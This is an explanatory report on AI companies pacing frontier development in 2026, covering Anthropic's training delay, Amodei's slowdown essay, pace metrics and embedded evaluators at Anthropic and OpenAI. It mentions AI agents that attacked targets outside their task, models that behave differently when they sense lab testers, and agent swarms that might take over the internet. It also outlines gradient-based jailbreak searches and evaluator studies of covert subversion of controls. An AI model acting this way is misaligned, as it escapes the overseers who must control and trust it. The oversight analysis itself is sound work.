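In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. It used that freedom later that year. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

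*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei described two other delays. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. It had also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

The delay probably set Anthropic back. If the company leads a rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up half that lead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Yet its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, though one day's trading is weak evidence of the pause's long-term effect on the company.

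This pause makes the claim that no company can pause alone look too strong, at least for a few weeks. It does not show that Anthropic could have kept its old promise, which might have required a much longer stop. Defenders of version 3.0 can also argue that a company that wants to be careful does not need a halt clause. But Anthropic chose when to begin this pause and will decide when it ends. Amodei said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, but his announcement gave no test result or security standard that would determine whether to extend it.

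Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be a serious deception, which an employee would probably expose. Anthropic's original training schedule and its records of computer use from November to January would settle the question.

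## The September 2026 call by company leaders to slow down

Anthropic's six-week delay followed an essay published on 12 September 2026, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX quickly agreed. Amodei asked for slower progress rather than the stop that signatories of the pause letter had called for, and most of his plan depended on rivals and governments.

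### A resignation and an essay

A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the people building these systems "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, who had defended Anthropic's first policy as a better kind of pause, replied that Coxon was right and estimated the risk at above 10 percent within ten years.

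Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought the essay was not necessarily a response to Coxon. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two other reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, where a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

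Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the essay, Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Musk had also signed the pause letter. Days before the essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had already written that the company would support international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

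### The three steps

As a first step, Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators lasting access to its offices and systems, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trained its models. Anthropic adopted this step immediately and unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Nobody could verify a promise to slow development without outside evaluators, although giving them access does not itself slow development.

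In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei thought some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, also called for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models.

In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists Amodei's options in order of difficulty. The easiest was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to Cold War treaties that capped the number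 of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it would not limit what either country builds.

### How this differs from a pause

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Amodei's essay, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
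| Stop or slow down? | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Keep training, but improve models more slowly |
| Until when? | For at least six months | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | No fixed end, though an extra year or two would help |
| Who checks? | Outside experts | Not stated | Evaluators inside each company |
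| Who enforces it? | Governments, if companies do not stop quickly | Not stated, but a prohibition implies governments | Nobody at first, then governments if they agree |

Amodei's call resembles a halt clause without a threshold, because he wanted companies to slow down without waiting for a test to reveal a new danger. But how much each company slows down depends on how long it needs to make its models safe and on whether evaluators confirm that it has done so.

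The essay links to the pause letter and rejects it. Amodei wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research but a weaker objection to the letter as a whole, whose signatories wanted the time for shared safety protocols and new regulation. Neither required more capable models, and Amodei was still asking for common standards and outside checks three years later.

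There is little sign that the scientists' public statements influenced the essay. The events Amodei says convinced him were all recent. Scientists inside the companies may have had more effect, since Coxon's warning drew public and congressional attention in the same week.

Some outside researchers thought the plan too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the view of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group thought the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. Lifland expected that making the risk very small would take many years of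 slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, while Amodei hoped for a year or two. They therefore disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, and anyone who shares Lifland's view has to treat the third step as essential.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI companies agreed to delay better models, their customers could complain that they had lost the benefit of competition. Amodei therefore wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), there was nobody in Europe to ask for one.

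Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety. He and Amodei were partly talking about different things. Any company can delay its own model or let in outside evaluators without consulting a rival, but legal risk arises when companies decide together how fast to develop AI.

Industry critics distrusted the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a "ruse" and suggested another way to organise safety talks. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published responses from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

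Within about a week of the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. They built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei's remark could also help the defence, because saying that coordination would need a waiver implies that it has not happened yet. Competitors may lawfully reach the same decision separately, but several rivals publicly endorsed the proposal within hours, which the subscribers can argue amounted to accepting an offer.

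### Opposition from the president and the industry

The second and third steps need the US government, and President Trump dismissed the fears behind them. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, The Times of Israel reported. On 14 September he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. But his administration signed a voluntary accord with AI companies at the end of the month.

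Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most developers depend on, also opposed slowing down, saying "Run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Meta's opposition matters more than Nvidia's for a voluntary agreement, because the companies that joined would have to let a wealthy competitor catch up or overtake them.

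### Did the appeal serve Anthropic's interests?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was also preparing to go public. In a newsletter, Karpf wrote that Amodei was very worried, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". OpenAI said it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety work. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

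Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on its design. Suppose a rival is three months behind. If everyone works at half speed, the rival will need six months to reach the leader's current level, so the lead lasts longer. If everyone must stop at the same level of capability, the rival can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei's general call could have led to either arrangement.

Amodei responded to such suspicions by saying that Anthropic had warned about the risks for years, even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture its regulators. In November he added that it had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Rivals' endorsements also count against the idea that only Anthropic would benefit, although all the established companies might gain if new rules kept out smaller ones. Musk had a further interest, since Anthropic buys a lot of computing capacity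 from him.

Another of Karpf's criticisms holds even if Amodei was sincere. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf argued that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom a company has invited in has no such power, which is a good reason for governments to require access, as Amodei also wanted.

### How to measure the pace

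Companies cannot limit the pace of AI development without a way to measure it. In September Anthropic suggested tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in November and published OpenAI's figures for it. He mentioned the need for shared safety measures and linked to Amodei's essay, according to the extract in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

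Pachocki's measure is pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gives the correct piece a probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −log *p*, and its overall loss is the average over many pieces. A related number, perplexity, is 8 for a model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, and 4 for a model that gives it one in four. Lower values of both loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

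Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. This is an if-then commitment triggered by general ability instead of a particular danger. Because the limits would hold back the leader, they would also give competitors time to catch up.

Kaplan responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

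Loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach it to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

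Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite if a Z appears in the test, and its developer can say that it is far from the limit. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but might miss a subtler one.

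Kaplan's third concern was that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thought was more likely to give models goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and had evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This partly agrees with Pachocki, who had acknowledged that loss does not capture later training and had asked for other measurements too.

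Larsen and colleagues supported a limit on loss despite its faults, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki had not named one. Larsen and colleagues also warned that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held and, if it lapsed, could use them all at once to quickly make up much of the lost progress. Outsiders can compare only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves, because each company measures loss on its own data, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Larsen and colleagues thought a third party could fairly easily create a shared test.

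Kaplan's additional measures come closer to what worries Amodei, but outsiders would find them harder to check. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, in which case publishing enough evidence to verify a slowdown could partly undo it.

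### Has anyone slowed down?

Two developers are known to have held back particular work. OpenAI said in August, before Amodei's essay, that it would slow the development of Astra because of the danger of cyberattacks. Anthropic delayed its next model in November, although it had earlier argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (quoted in Downes, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

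Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time. If each model must wait before helping to build the next, a 14-day rule allows up to 26 generations a year, while a 90-day rule allows up to four. A 14-day wait will make little difference while a new generation takes months to build, but it would matter if AI cut that time to a few weeks.

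These measures have not yet produced a visible slowdown across the industry. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were still growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. They tested public models, so their results would not reveal a delay to a model Anthropic had yet to train. Altman's version of pacing is even harder to verify. He said progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", so an evaluator would have to estimate how fast OpenAI would have gone without the extra precautions.

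## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator needs to see much more than a company's finished models to work out how fast the company would otherwise have gone. In May 2024 Bengio and colleagues asked governments to require developers to give external auditors on-site, white-box and fine-tuning access from the start of a model's development. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to let outside teams work in their offices, on terms the companies set themselves. Those terms meet some parts of the scientists' standard better than others.

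### What an evaluator can find with more access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, compares several kinds of access. An evaluator with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it (train it further). "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company made and uses the model.

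| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | Abilities and faults that show up in ordinary use |
| White-box | Read activations and calculate how each input affects the output | Rare inputs that defeat the safeguards; signs of reasoning that the model does not write down |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model a little further | Abilities that the model has but has learned to withhold |
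| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code and internal test results | Rewards that encourage bad behaviour; tests that the model saw during training |
| On-site, from the start | Question staff and follow a model through its training | Dangers that arise before release; gaps between written rules and actual practice |

Suppose a tester is looking for a string of 20 tokens, or pieces of text, that makes a model drop its refusals. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 20 × 50,000, or a million, ways to change one token. A black-box tester can only try them one by one. A white-box tester can calculate a gradient, which roughly estimates the effect of every change at once, and then try only the most promising ones. If neither tester finds anything, the white-box result is much better evidence that the safeguards are strong.

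A model that refuses every question about pathogens will do badly on a biology test, however much it knows, unless the tester first fine-tunes it to stop refusing.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures. For example, prompting a model cannot show whether the company's monitors cover every place where its staff use the model.

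Models may also behave differently when something suggests they are being tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer people from AI labs more cautiously, after longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so an evaluator who only reads a model's text could easily miss the change in behaviour. White-box access might help, though Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, said the field does not really know how to solve this.

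Companies worry that wider access makes a model easier to steal. Casper and colleagues reply that evaluators can run white-box tests without their own copy of the weights, either through a restricted interface or on the company's secured machines. This is a good reason to put evaluators on site, but the company then supplies the equipment and can see how they use it.

### The short tests that came before

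OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and release candidates. It had worked with the British and American government institutes and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

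Researchers without such an agreement had less protection. In March 2024, hundreds of them signed an open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*, because they feared that companies would sue them or close their accounts for testing a model's safeguards. They asked companies to promise not to punish research done in good faith. Such a promise would let people investigate a product without the company's invitation, though it would not give them deeper access.

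METR (2026) checked Claude Mythos 5.1 at Anthropic's invitation. It had access to the model for ten business days through an API, the interface that software developers use, and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

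Evaluators can learn a fair amount about a model from such a check, but much less about the company. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same way, it found a substantial improvement on tasks with verifiable answers, and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. It referred readers to a second assessment, which it had made using much more internal information, for a broader view of how far AI had automated Anthropic's research.

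### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine the material and report their conclusions.

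Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. This is an improvement on the spring, when Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of the February Risk Report. Anthropic can still require redactions. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the company could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. He ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

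"Proprietary" is the broadest of these terms. It covers nearly everything about how a company trains its models, and much of that is also evidence about risk. Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since no company could sensibly let an evaluator publish its security weaknesses. But the right to publish is of little use if a company can remove every fact that supports the evaluator's conclusion.

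Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and with the consultancy Accenture. These evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. In October Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reports.

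### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR published the first major result of its work inside Anthropic on 5 November. It investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the development that had alarmed Amodei in September. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before the announcement about employee-like access. METR's access was therefore unusually deep for most of that time, but not necessarily as broad as the new arrangement allows.

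| | Ordinary test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Assessment of Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 business days of API access | 11 weeks |
| Evidence from Anthropic | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, surveys, about 15 interviews |
| METR's own tests | A few tests of the model | None of the unreleased models |
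| Control of the text | Anthropic could edit the summary | METR decided the conclusions; Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Payment to METR | None | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |

METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over 11 weeks, that is a little more than six months of work for one person.

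The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its central estimate was that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other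 companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Taking other evidence into account, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check. The first reports left out much of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that the company is developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This is a fair summary, but it omits that the figure could be 1.3 and might not apply to open-ended work.

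METR then looked for the cause and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. If the pace has doubled and 80 percent of the increase comes from AI, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

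In interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. Faster researchers also still have to wait for training runs to finish.

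In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite its limits and notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What readers could not see

METR's access exposed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. The public Risk Report of August said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

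The difference is small, but it matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. "Roughly two," unlike "less than two," suggests that the company may have reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

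Readers of the main assessment face a similar problem, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

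Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check, but defended withholding the details because they had commercial value and might speed up competitors' work. METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa.

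Cotra (2026), who studies AI risk, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor normally checks a clear claim against an accepted standard. Cotra pointed out that companies do not make structured claims about the loss of control over AI, and that there are no agreed methods for measuring it. Researchers cannot develop a standard if the evidence stays hidden and everyone has to trust an evaluator's opinion.

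A compromise might be to let a second group see the redacted material and say whether it supports METR's conclusions. That would show readers whether experts agree, without giving the details to competitors. It would not help much with Cotra's larger aim, because other scientists still could not learn from the evidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. On 9 October, before announcing such an arrangement, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute partly concerned contact with METR.

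OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke company policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

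Both accounts may be true, since an employee could break a rule on confidential information while telling an evaluator something true and important about safety. An outsider would need to know what the three disclosed, what the rules allowed and whether OpenAI enforced them equally against other staff to judge whether the company acted reasonably, and none of this is public.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make an evaluator's job harder. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because even a million documents are useless to someone who does not know where to look.

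### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each one has a particular subject to investigate.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
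| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Results mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, should follow |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

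Goodfire studies how models work internally, so its assignment most clearly requires white-box access. But its main audience is the AI company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help.

Apollo's assignment comes closest to testing a safety case. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, which OpenAI has expressed as claims: training did not reward models for subverting controls, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim could turn out to be false, and Apollo will be able to examine training data and earlier versions of models as well as finished ones. This follows Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes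 that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo also warned in that paper that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo might verify this from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep an accurate but embarrassing statement out of a report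 when there is no other proof.

Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce will be able to read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The two sides intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027.

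The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap, because a main reason to embed evaluators is that dangers can arise before release. OpenAI partly addresses this gap by letting the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board see Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The directors could then choose to act on a danger that the public cannot read about.

All four evaluators may publish, but OpenAI can ask them to delay. A delay can be justified when a report describes a weakness that the company needs time to fix. Delaying a general conclusion about risk is much harder to justify, especially if the company releases the model in the meantime.

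Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI chose credible partners but has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may offer more later, but the current agreements are narrower than Anthropic's with METR. One advantage of OpenAI's approach is that four groups with different methods are less likely to share a blind spot than one group of six.

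### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind and Meta have let outsiders examine some of their work, but neither is known to have hosted an outside team with employee-like access. METR lists both, along with Amazon, among the companies that joined pilot risk assessments and supplied access to their models. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that the UK AI Security Institute had received early access and that Apollo Research and other specialists had assessed the model independently.

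METR allowed companies to leave the pilot that led to its Frontier Risk Report without publicity. This probably made it easier to recruit four large rivals, but it also meant a company could have quit to avoid an unfavourable assessment without the public learning that it had taken part.

xAI is not on METR's list of partners. Musk, who runs it, endorsed Amodei's essay in September, and its parent company SpaceX has promised the White House to hire outside auditors, as have Google and Meta. None of this gives an evaluator a desk at xAI yet.

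### How independent are the evaluators?

The writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that even METR's arrangement is not a meaningful check, because METR is too close to Anthropic, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

The financial objection to METR is the weakest one, because METR takes no payment from Anthropic for these assessments and is funded by donations. It does accept free use of companies' models, which helps its research, but that is a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee would be. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Accenture is harder to judge because in December 2025 it announced a business partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company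 they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets these criteria depends on how much the partnership is worth to it.

Social ties are a bigger problem for METR. It has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR also advised Anthropic on its first responsible scaling policy, so it is now assessing a company whose approach it helped design. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and thinks the same rules would require METR to withdraw.

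Moving into the office could make this worse. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that Amodei's plan was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worries that evaluators will go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise friends. This problem has no complete solution, because he also wants evaluators to talk to people, and people talk more freely to someone they know. Rotating the team would help, and so would barring evaluators from taking a job at the company soon afterwards. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

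METR answers that its highest priority is to be accurate and impartial, and that it discloses the conflicts of interest it cannot remove. Its record is also some evidence that it does not only want to please its host. In May it publicly called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and in November it disagreed with the company about a threshold that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to be safely below.

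However, METR has acknowledged subtler effects. It wrote that its dependence on good relationships with companies had influenced the design of its pilot and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not especially relevant. Any careful writer does the same, but an evaluator who needs to be invited back may demand stronger evidence for unfavorable findings than for favorable ones.

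Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. Six people cannot cover every role at Anthropic. They can investigate one subject well, as METR did with research speed, but the public should not assume they have checked the subjects they did not choose.

The comparison with resident bank examiners best describes where the evaluators sit. The evaluators lack the examiners' power to impose penalties, which Karpf stressed, and their legal right to see records. The main federal supervisor of national banks gets most of its funding from fees those banks pay, but a bank cannot refuse to pay because it dislikes a report. METR has more freedom to publish its findings than the examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential. Legal powers do not prevent examiners from being captured by the banks they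 supervise. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released secret recordings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to confront Goldman Sachs.

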